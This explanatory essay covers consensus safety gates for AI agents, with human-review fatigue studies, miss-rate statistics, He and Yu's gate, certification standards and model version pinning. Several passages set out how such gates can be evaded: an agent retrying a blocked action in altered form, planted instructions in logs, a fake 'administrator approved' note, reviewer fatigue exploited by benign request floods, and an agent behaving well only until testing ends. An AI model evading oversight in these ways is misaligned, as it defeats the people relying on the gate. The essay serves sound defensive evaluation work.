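The amount of human review also depends on how well a system identifies its doubtful decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

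### Do human reviewers stay accurate?

The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewers in the example also caught 13.6%, they would stop about 12 of the 90 unsafe actions that the gate sent them, while blocking those actions outright would stop all 90.

By the study's figures, these testers would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Careful engineers protecting their own systems might catch more.

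The rarity of unsafe actions is a problem in itself. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because the rarity had biased all of them towards answering "normal". The unsafe actions in the example are more than thirty times rarer than the cancerous images were.

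Epping and colleagues found a partial remedy on a medical labelling platform, where workers received feedback on some of the images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled, and workers missed fewer of them when they made up 50% of the feedback images rather than 20%. A company could similarly mix known dangerous commands into its reviewers' queue and tell the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The experiment used cell images, so it can't show how well this would work for agent actions.

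Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents had improved.

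Reviewers may also be unaware of what they miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a test fail. When the tests passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained confident after running general checks that couldn't reveal it. If a gate escalates on disagreement, the reviewer at least knows that something is in dispute, but gets no prompt to look closer when all the judges approve.

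Some approval requests don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a setup script authorises whatever code is inside it.

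Reid and colleagues use the term *oversight saturation* for the point at which agents act faster than people can review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what might happen beyond that point. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, escalating every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

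An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending 50 harmless requests before a malicious one. If the gate escalates 88% of harmless requests, the reviewer has already seen 44 and approves the malicious one about 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the reviewer has seen 13 and still catches it. As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which nobody has yet fitted to data on people reviewing agent actions.

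*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends protecting reviewers by rotating them between tasks, dividing long jobs into shifts and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from making the decision. These measures require more people or more of their time.

When a classifier blocks an action by Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. This avoids many escalations, because the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one more attempt instead of an interruption. But the agent can also retry a dangerous action in a different form, which the classifier might not catch.

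## Why can a gate that does well on a benchmark fail in deployment?

Semantic Quorum Assurance, a gate developed by He and Yu, addresses several of the problems with consensus described so far. It selects judges whose past errors differ and gives riskier changes more scrutiny. In its developers' tests, it approved only 0.3% of unsafe changes. Whether an operator could expect the same rate in deployment depends on how the developers obtained that figure.

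### From contract to execution

Suppose the agent in the firewall case has to use this gate.

1. The agent submits a *contract* that states the exact change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as "the database is online". It attaches a record of what it observed, which tools it ran and why it chose the change.
2. The control software gives the contract a risk score between 0 and 1.
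3. A fixed procedure selects the judges. It favours those with a good track record in that area and skips any whose past errors correlate too strongly with those of a judge already on the panel. Riskier contracts get more judges and a stricter limit on correlation. In the tests, panels had two, four or seven judges.
4. Each judge reads the contract, the evidence and a copy of the relevant system settings, in a sandbox with no network connection.
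5. Each judge signs its vote.
6. The control software adds up the weighted approvals and checks for vetoes. The total it requires rises with the risk score.
7. The execution gate repeats the selection procedure, to make sure nobody has substituted a friendlier panel. It also checks the signatures and confirms that the system hasn't changed since the vote. Only then does it open the firewall.

In the tests, the median check took 1.45 seconds for the least risky changes and 4.12 seconds for the riskiest. The average cost ranged from about half a cent to eight cents.

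The risk score depends mainly on the worst aspect of a change. Let *B* be the share of the system that the change affects, *P* the level of access it needs, *I* how hard it is to undo, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *U* the uncertainty in the evidence, all between 0 and 1. Then

base = max(*BP*, γ*I*, λ*D*)

risk = 1 − (1 − base)(1 − η*U*)

where γ, λ and η are settings between 0 and 1. In an invented example, γ and λ are 1 and η is 0.5. The firewall change has *BP* = 0.16, *I* = 0.3, *D* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.4, so the base is 0.9 and the risk is 0.92. If a faulty record lists the customer database as test data, *D* might be only 0.1. The base then falls to 0.3 and the risk to 0.44. The error that misleads the judges could therefore also reduce their number and lower the threshold for approval.

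### What a valid signature proves

Each signature covers the contract, the evidence, and the judge's identity, role, vote, confidence and reasons. After an accident, investigators could see which judges approved the change and what evidence they had. He and Yu also argue that nobody can make a change without a valid set of votes, as long as every change must go through the gate and the gate's keys stay secret.

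The signatures don't show that the votes were right. If all the judges believe that a blocked port is causing the timeouts, they will sign valid approvals, and the gate, working as designed, will open the database to the Internet. Similarly, signing the evidence shows that nobody altered the log after the agent submitted it, but the signature would be just as valid if the telemetry had been false from the start, as it was in Xia's tests.

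He and Yu claim a guarantee only for the procedure. They estimate the safety of its decisions from 500 test scenarios.

### Two misses in 600 trials

He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates instead of taking them from real operations. The templates cover twelve kinds of change to databases, access rights and server clusters, such as deleting old backups or editing firewall rules. Of the 500 scenarios, 310 are safe, 150 are unsafe and 40 are ambiguous. Public incidents and known bad practices inspired 96 of the unsafe ones, though the names, logs and settings are invented. A program labelled each scenario using fixed rules about the outcome, and He and Yu then checked the labels.

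They used 100 scenarios to calibrate the gate and tested it on the other 400, of which 250 were safe, 120 unsafe and 30 ambiguous. Because a model's verdict can vary between runs, they ran each safe or unsafe scenario five times. This gave 600 trials with unsafe changes, and the 0.3% corresponds to two of them.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
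| Panel of identical models | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The fall from 18.5% to 0.3% doesn't measure the benefit of adding judges, because the 18.5% comes from an agent reviewing its own proposal. One independent judge might have done much better. Comparing the full gate with the panel of identical models doesn't isolate the benefit of variety either, because He and Yu built that panel from a compact, fast model, while the full gate could also use two frontier models from different companies. The difference between the two panels therefore reflects both variety and stronger models.

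He and Yu give a 95% interval of 0% to 0.8% for the rate of unsafe approvals. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 120 unsafe scenarios, keeping each scenario's five runs together. But redrawing the same scenarios can't reveal a kind of failure that none of them contained. If a gate always gives the same verdict on a scenario, repeat runs add no information, and even a perfect score on 120 independent scenarios is consistent with a miss rate of 2.5%. Scenarios from the same template also resemble each other, so these 120 probably provide less information than 120 unrelated ones would.

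He and Yu give no results for the ambiguous scenarios, in which the evidence lacks something a careful judge would need. One example is a request to change a database password with no record of whether the programs that use it are ready. The right response is to reject the request or ask a human. An operator whose records are often incomplete would need to know how often the gate approves such requests.

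The gate's choice of judges also rests on little data. He and Yu used the 100 calibration scenarios to estimate the correlation between each pair of judges' errors separately for three areas of work. Only 30 of those scenarios were unsafe, or about ten per area. A judge that misses 10% of unsafe changes would miss about one in each area, which is too few to show whether two judges tend to miss the same ones.

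He and Yu simulated the effect of stronger correlation between judges' errors. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. They assumed one particular pattern of shared errors, though, and acknowledge that their pairwise estimates may miss failures that appear only when three or more judges err together.

### How many trials a low miss rate requires

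The 2.5% figure comes from a short calculation. If a gate misses a share *p* of unsafe actions and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e* to the power of −*pN*. Taking logarithms gives *pN* ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper bound is

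*p* ≈ 3/*N*

With 120 trials, the bound is 2.5%. The table shows how many unsafe actions a tester needs to establish a given bound on the miss rate with 95% confidence. The last column applies if one action in 10,000 is unsafe and the tester collects the unsafe actions from ordinary traffic.

| Miss rate to support | Unsafe actions needed, no misses | Unsafe actions needed, one miss | Ordinary actions to search, no misses |
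|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300 million |

An operator may well need the bottom row. In the earlier example, where a company's agents attempt 100 unsafe actions a day, a gate that misses 2.5% of them lets through about 900 a year. A gate that misses 0.3% lets through about 110, and one that misses 1 in 10,000 lets through about four.

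The main obstacle is finding 30,000 independent unsafe actions that resemble those the gate will check in deployment, and labeling them correctly. Running the judges on them would cost only $2,400, at eight cents a check.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks against the charge that they are nearly worthless. If a harm occurs in 1% of cases, 299 trials are enough to detect it with 95% confidence, and many public benchmarks are larger than that. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. For example, a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely if a model's harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it barely helps a tester tell the two rates apart.

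Kaur also shows that a more discriminating test can require fewer trials. If an attack gets past 90% of bad gates but only 10% of good ones, one failed attempt lowers the odds that the gate is bad by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the gate's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and a tester would first have to find an attack that separates good gates from bad ones.

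### When testing cannot reach the target

Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

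Adding redundant versions doesn't avoid the problem, because testers then have to show that the versions rarely fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

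The same mistake is possible with far fewer trials. Suppose two judges each miss 1% of unsafe actions and both miss the same action 0.1% of the time, ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent. In a test with 500 unsafe actions, each judge will miss about five, and there is a 61% chance that no action is missed by both. A developer who then assumes independence and multiplies the two miss rates will report that the gate misses 1 in 10,000 unsafe actions, when it actually misses 1 in 1,000.

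Butler and Finelli's conclusion applies to extreme reliability targets, and a target of 1 in 10,000 for a consensus gate isn't that extreme. Developers can test whether a gate meets it, though this takes substantial resources. But they can't show that a gate meets a much lower target by testing judges separately and assuming that their errors are independent.

Under the model in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), someone who starts with no other information should give even odds that a system that has run without failing will run for the same length of time again before it fails. By the same reasoning, a gate that has stopped 30,000 unsafe actions without a miss has about an even chance of stopping all of the next 30,000, which is 300 days' worth at 100 a day.

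Other evidence can usually add only a little to this confidence. If a developer's last five gates all met their target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%, as the chance that the next one will. This figure holds only if the new gate is similar to the earlier ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity between pieces of software.

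### Different actions, and fewer unsafe ones

All these calculations assume that the unsafe actions in the test are like the ones in deployment. When they aren't, which is called *distribution shift*, the measured rate may not apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability is always relative to the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in the areas its developers had tuned it for and 52.9% in other areas.

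He and Yu warn that their templates may leave out rare interactions between cloud services and an organisation's particular habits. Their scenarios also don't cover financial transactions, AI model training or systems that control physical equipment, so a bank couldn't assume that the 0.3% applies to its payments.

Unsafe actions are also much rarer in deployment than in the test. They made up about a third of the safe and unsafe scenarios in the test, and 93.9% of the gate's rejections were correct. If only one action in 10,000 is unsafe, nearly all of the gate's rejections will be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a million actions a day.

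Unsafe actions are rare in real traffic, which makes distribution shift hard to avoid. A tester who samples that traffic gets realistic actions but almost no unsafe ones. The tester can write thousands of unsafe actions instead, but they will cover only the kinds of danger the tester thought of.

### Many actions in a row

Each of He and Yu's scenarios contains one proposed change, but an agent may make dozens during a task. If the gate wrongly rejects 3.1% of safe changes and its errors are independent, a task with 50 safe changes has a 79% chance of at least one wrong rejection.

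Two changes can also be safe separately and harmful together. Suppose one agent asks to delete backup A because backup B exists, while another asks to delete B because A exists. Considered separately, each request is safe, and the judges are right to approve it. In the basic design, any change to the system cancels pending votes, so deleting A would force a new vote on B. But He and Yu found that this would delay unrelated work, so they propose tracking changes separately for each group of resources. If A and B are in different groups, both approvals could remain valid and the company could lose both backups. The gate could prevent this by checking, at the moment of deletion, that another backup still exists.

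### Changes to the gate itself

A test result applies to the particular models and prompts tested. He and Yu treat their calibration as temporary because a provider can update a model without any change to the gate. The operator may not notice, as when Yang requested one Claude model and an older version answered nearly half the batches.

A judge's prompt can matter as much as its model. He and Yu gave each judge a role with its own instructions, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. When they replaced these roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 14.8% and wrong rejections from 3.1% to 15.1%. A role can also determine which records a judge may read, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

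Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing one fault in a program can introduce another, and that the only way to be confident in the repair seems to be a long period of use in which it causes no failures. If a developer rewrites a gate's prompt after a miss, the 30,000 earlier trials tested only the old version. The developer can rerun them cheaply, but a gate adjusted repeatedly to pass the same cases may do worse on new ones.

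### Wrong labels

A few wrong labels can hide most of a gate's misses. If five of He and Yu's 250 test scenarios labelled safe were really unsafe, and the gate approved all five, the test would count those approvals as correct. With the right labels, the test would have 125 unsafe scenarios and the miss rate would be about 4.3% instead of 0.3%. Nobody has shown that these labels are wrong, but He and Yu acknowledge that another organisation might classify some changes differently.

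The judges in this test also had information they may lack in deployment. The labels depended partly on whether the change would break a condition stated in the contract, and the judges could read those conditions. In deployment, the agent proposing the change writes the contract. An agent that doesn't realise it is about to delete the only backup may also fail to state that a backup must remain.

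### Opponents who adapt

The 3/*N* rule doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the gate's mistakes. Suppose a gate misses 0.1% of unsafe actions. An attacker who can try 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If one works reliably, the attacker can reuse it, and the gate will miss close to 100% of those attempts.

He and Yu's judges are exposed to planted instructions because they read text that an attacker may have written, such as an error message in a log. The design separates instructions from data and relies on different models being unlikely to follow the same planted instruction. He and Yu accept that some risk remains, and their reported tests don't measure it. An attacker might also behave normally until testing ends. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that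 a finite test can't rule this out.

### Testing in stages

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. They combine simulations with observational data, comparisons with a suitable baseline and *red teaming*, in which testers look for ways to make the system fail. They stress that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe system, so testing each agent separately isn't enough.

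A consensus gate could first be tested in a simulation like He and Yu's. It could then judge real proposals while people still make the decisions, and after that control only changes that are easy to undo. Each stage would replace some invented cases with real ones and could reveal missing records or unexpected combinations of actions before they do serious damage.

Staged testing measures false alarms much faster than misses. A trial with 10,000 ordinary actions would give a good estimate of how often the gate stops safe work, but it would contain only about one unsafe action. Misses are also harder to notice, because people usually complain when the gate rejects a change but may not notice an unsafe change it approved until something breaks.

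He and Yu recommend comparing past votes with what happened after each change. Checking approvals at random would be slow. If the company with a million actions a day had a gate with a 0.3% miss rate and audited 1,000 approved actions daily, it would find a miss about once every nine years. Planting known dangerous proposals in the queue, with execution disabled for them, would produce an estimate of the miss rate much sooner, but only for the kinds of danger someone thought to plant.

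## What separates a research prototype from a certified production system?

A developer who calls a gate safe could mean any of four things. The gate may have done well in its developers' own tests, as He and Yu's did when it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes. It may have a proven limit on its errors under stated assumptions, as consensus sampling does. It may be in daily use as part of a product, like the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent. Or an authorised independent body may have assessed it against a named standard for a stated use, which would make it a *certified system*.

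None of these claims implies another. Anthropic's classifier is in use, yet it missed 17% of the dangerous actions from real sessions. A theorem about a gate can be correct even if nobody has built the gate. The word "certified" is confusing here because researchers often use it for a result they have proved mathematically. Three recent papers use it this way for AI agents, but each means something different by it.

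### A limit on unsafe actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules. The assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, pay any recipient more than a set amount per day, or send anything after the user withdraws its access.

Ordinary code can enforce the payment limit perfectly by keeping a running total for each recipient and refusing any payment that would exceed the limit. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule without blocking permitted actions only if every violation happens at a definite step that the gate can recognise. The gate can't enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" in this way. When the agent proposes a payment, nothing has gone wrong yet, and blocking it would also stop payments that the agent was going to confirm.

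The rule about personal data is different because somebody has to decide whether an email contains any. Ray's proof assumes that the gate receives the right answer. If a judge supplies the answer, the gate will miss any personal data that the judge misses.

For fallible judges, Ray offers a statistical guarantee based on conformal prediction. Suppose a task has up to 50 actions, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance that an unsafe one gets through. Limiting misses to 0.1% of unsafe actions is enough, because 50 chances of 0.1% add up to at most 5%. This again requires at least 999 labelled unsafe actions. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole tasks, which avoids dividing the 5% by 50.

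A gate that blocks everything satisfies this guarantee. In Ray's tests, 23 judges scored 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a 5% limit on misses, the calibrated gate blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used, because it had too few attackers' goals for calibration. A 5% limit requires at least 19, but Ray calibrated on half of the instructions at a time, which left 17 or 18. With a 10% limit, the gate using Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals and blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

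The guarantee also assumes that unsafe actions in deployment resemble those in the calibration set. Ray added a short note to the text the judges read, and the note claimed that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Under attack, Ray's bound grows by the largest possible rise in the miss rate for every action in the task. If that rise is 20 points, a 5% bound reaches 100% on a task with only five actions.

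Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent 949 times without a gate and 949 times with a strict one. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. Either the gate caused those five by changing the agent's later actions, or they reflect ordinary variation between runs. A test on a fixed list of actions can't reveal attacks that the gate causes.

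One of Ray's results applies directly to consensus gates. For each miss rate, the information the judges read sets a lowest achievable false-alarm rate, however the judges are combined. Adding judges may bring a gate closer to this limit, but getting past it requires new information.

### One decision, if the record is nearly right

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies a single decision against small errors in the data behind it. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The score is recorded as coming from a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. But the source label may be out of date, and if the score came from a sanctions screen, the limit is 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher than the recorded one.

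| Error in the record | Highest possible score | Limit | Approval allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Score has changed | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Source label is wrong | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

Two specialist reviewers, one checking for a changed score and the other for a wrong label, would both approve this transaction. Each would be right about its own check, but the transaction could still break the policy if both errors occurred together. CAGE tries every combination of errors within a declared *budget*, which here allows one wrong label and a change of up to 0.10 in the score. It approves an action only if the policy allows it under every combination.

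If the policy exists as suitable code, CAGE can prove that an approved action complies with it everywhere within the budget. Delattre and colleagues call such a decision *policy-certified*. If the policy exists only as examples, they train a neural network to imitate it and prove that the network's approval holds throughout the budget. Such a decision is *gate-certified*, but the network may have learned the policy wrongly. In one test, 8.2% of gate-certified approvals were for actions that the real policy would forbid somewhere within the budget.

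The proof also doesn't cover errors larger than the budget. In tests with card transactions, more than 5% of scores had changed by over 0.10 after about ten seconds. As Delattre and colleagues allowed older data, wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. None of these wrong approvals occurred within the budget, so the certificate was still valid while the system became less safe. The budget also excludes compromised data sources, so the certificate wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Xia's simulated grid.

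The caution moderately limits automation. The version that reads the policy directly cleared 57% of card transactions and 46% of decisions about server data without human review, while the versions with a learned gate cleared only 2% to 14%.

### A minimum success rate for a chain of agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a certificate as a lower limit on reliability together with its assumptions and scope. The scope consists of the kinds of task, the model versions and the arrangement of agents tested. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies.

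One method finds the lowest possible chance that every agent in a group succeeds, without assuming that the agents fail independently. Suppose agents A, B and C each succeed on 60% of tasks, and any two of them both succeed on 46.5%. Then A succeeds while B fails on 13.5% of tasks, and A succeeds while C fails on another 13.5% at most. All three therefore succeed on at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of tasks. Knowing only that each agent succeeds 60% of the time would give a lower limit of zero.

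With more agents, the calculation uses linear programming and allows for sampling error. On 717 tasks with four agents, data on pairs gave a lower limit of 24.6% on how often all four succeed, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%. "Certified" here means that the 41.2% limit holds with 95% confidence. A developer who has run all the agents on the same tasks can instead count directly how often they all succeeded, as Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend.

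Simulations also show how a statistical certificate can fail without warning. The simulated results matched a standard model of correlated failures for each agent and each pair of agents, but not for all three agents together. A lower limit calculated from the standard model should have been correct 95% of the time, but it was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000. More data made the certificate worse because the estimate became more precise around the wrong value.

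Across 6,000 tasks in the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another running the same model. When either agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. The figure was still 79% when the second agent came from a different company. But the second agent worked from the first one's output, so many of these joint failures may come from inherited mistakes. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often judges that vote separately would fail together.

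The simpler certificates assume that tasks are independent and come from the same source. Another doesn't assume independence and lets the developer check the results after every task. It works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. With one setting for a target success rate of 80%, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The software issues the certificate when the stake reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row, or more tasks if some fail. If the agents' chance of success never exceeds 80%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

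Once issued, this certificate is permanent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software with a successful start followed by 340 failures in a row, and the certificate stayed in force. That is mathematically correct, because the certificate only establishes that the chance of success was above the target at some point. Operators need another way to tell whether the system works today.

### What an independent assessor examines

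Engineering certification starts with a system's intended use and the hazards of that use. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers automatic protection systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It sets requirements for every stage from hazard analysis through design and testing to operation and maintenance. Certification bodies assess systems against the standard, and accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies.

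The developer of the firewall gate would have to describe its use in more detail than "reviews cloud changes", stating which systems the gate protects, what a wrong approval could do to them, and how often an unsafe proposal is likely to arrive. The developer would then write requirements, such as "the gate must never open the customer database to addresses outside the company". *Traceability* means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

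Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such links. Two parts of an earlier version of their software stored the same information in different formats. A rule about leaked personal data worked when the software enforced it, but evaluated to false when the software measured compliance. The rule therefore had two different compliance rates, and the software reported no error.

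DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires more thorough tests where a failure would do more harm. At its strictest level, developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the gate opens the firewall only if the approvals reach the threshold and no judge vetoes. Three tests are enough:

- The approvals reach the threshold and nobody vetoes, so the change runs.
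- The approvals fall short and nobody vetoes, so the gate blocks the change.
- The approvals reach the threshold and a judge vetoes, so the gate blocks the change.

Checking that tests execute every line works for the code that counts the votes, but not for the language models that act as judges. A single prompt can execute nearly every line of the program that runs a model, yet the result shows almost nothing about which other commands the model would approve. EN 50716, a standard for railway software, lists artificial intelligence as not recommended at any safety integrity level.

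A developer could still seek certification for a deterministic part of the gate, such as a rule that blocks deletion of the last backup. The safety argument would then not rely on the judges, and their approval could never override the rule. The personal-data rule in Ray's example would remain uncertified, as would every other rule that depends on understanding text.

Protection systems often have redundant parts, so an assessor also looks for *common-cause failures*, in which one fault disables several parts at once. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) provides a method for estimating how much such faults in hardware raise the probability of failure. Engineers commonly assume that a fixed share of failures affects every redundant part, much like the shared cause in the simple model of correlated judges. But they can't use a share estimated for pressure sensors to predict how often language models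 will fail together.

The assessor must also be independent of the people who built the system. EN 50716 requires that different people write, test and verify the software, and that the assessor come from another organisational unit. Outside review could catch mistakes like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own earlier preprint, which reported that certificates based on the standard model became less reliable with more data. The simulation behind that claim could not have produced the effect.

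UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the firewall gate would need evidence that the agent cannot bypass it, that the judges rarely miss the same change, that the logs are accurate, and that a competent person answers each escalation. Strong evidence on one point doesn't make up for missing evidence on another. For example, a low miss rate measured on accurate logs leaves a gap in the argument if nobody has checked that the gate's logs are accurate.

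After release, the operator still has to record incidents, check whether the assumptions in the safety case hold, and name somebody with the authority to switch the agent off. If unsafe proposals turn out to be ten times as common as the developer assumed, the gate will let through about ten times as many, even if its miss rate hasn't changed.

### Is a 0.3% miss rate good enough for SIL 2?

IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), which set targets for how reliably a protective function must work. For a *low demand* function, which has to act no more than once a year, the target is an average probability of failing when needed. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists the same targets in a reference chart.

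| Level | Probability of failure on demand | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | at least 0.01, below 0.1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | at least 0.001, below 0.01 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | at least 0.0001, below 0.001 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | at least 0.00001, below 0.0001 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

He and Yu's 0.3% falls within the SIL 2 band. They don't claim SIL 2, and the number would not support such a claim.

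The standard limits dangerous failures per hour for functions that have to act more than once a year, so the low-demand limits don't apply to a busy gate. SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 2 requires fewer than one in a million. In the earlier example, a company's agents propose 100 unsafe actions a day, so a gate that misses 0.3% of them fails about once every three days. That is 0.0125 failures an hour, or 1,250 times the SIL 1 limit.

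The low-demand figure also describes a different kind of failure from a judge's wrong approval. Suppose a safety valve gets stuck about once in 100 years, and an annual test finds and fixes the fault. Each fault lasts half a year on average before the test finds it, so there is about a 0.5% chance that the valve is stuck when needed. Testing every six months halves that chance. But a judge that wrongly approves a particular firewall change will probably do so again even a minute after its last test, so testing it more often doesn't lower its miss rate.

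Besides meeting the numerical target for a level, the developer must follow a sufficiently rigorous design process and include the minimum redundancy that the standard demands. These requirements apply to the complete protective function, which for a gate would include the logs it reads, the code that counts the votes and the service that holds the credentials. Calling a judge "SIL 2" is therefore a mistake, as is calling a piece of software "SIL 2" without saying what it protects against.

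The choice of standard needs justification. IEC 61508 covers the prevention of injury and damage to people's health, including indirect harm through damage to property or the environment. A gate that protects a chemical plant clearly falls within its purpose. Leaking an online shop's customer records is a serious harm, but it falls mainly under security and privacy standards.

### Can a hosted model have a fixed version?

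A certificate applies to a particular version of a system. If a developer changes a certified protection system, somebody has to work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. With a hosted language model, the provider can change the system without the developer's knowledge, as when an older Claude model answered some of Yang's requests.

The most direct solution is to run an open-weight model on the company's own machines and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to detect any change to the model. The operator must also keep the prompt, the sampling settings and the software that runs the model constant, since each can affect a verdict. However, the best downloadable model may miss more unsafe actions than a hosted one.

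A company that uses a hosted model could ask the provider to promise a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement. The gate could also check the version reported with each verdict and reject verdicts from unexpected versions. This check would have exposed the substitutions in Yang's tests, but it would have left the gate without a usable verdict on 45% of the batches. It works only if the provider reports the version correctly.

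The gate also needs a rule for missing verdicts. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to run 2,000 tasks with one hosted model, 1,365 responses were unusable, nearly all of them empty. They recommend recording these as *unevaluated*, because counting them as successes would overstate the agents' reliability and counting them as failures would understate it. A gate that protects against irreversible actions should block an action when a required verdict is missing, and a developer who reports the gate's miss rate should also report how often verdicts were missing.

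Keeping a version fixed has its own risks. A newly discovered attack may require a quick change to a prompt or a model, but a safety assessor will want to repeat the tests first. As a compromise, the assessor could approve in advance a restricted mode in which the agent can read data but not change anything. The operator could then switch to that mode immediately while testing the new version.

### What the law can add

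Legal compliance doesn't always require an independent certificate. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a *safety component* as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A gate built from language models could meet this definition, but that alone would not make it high-risk under the Act.

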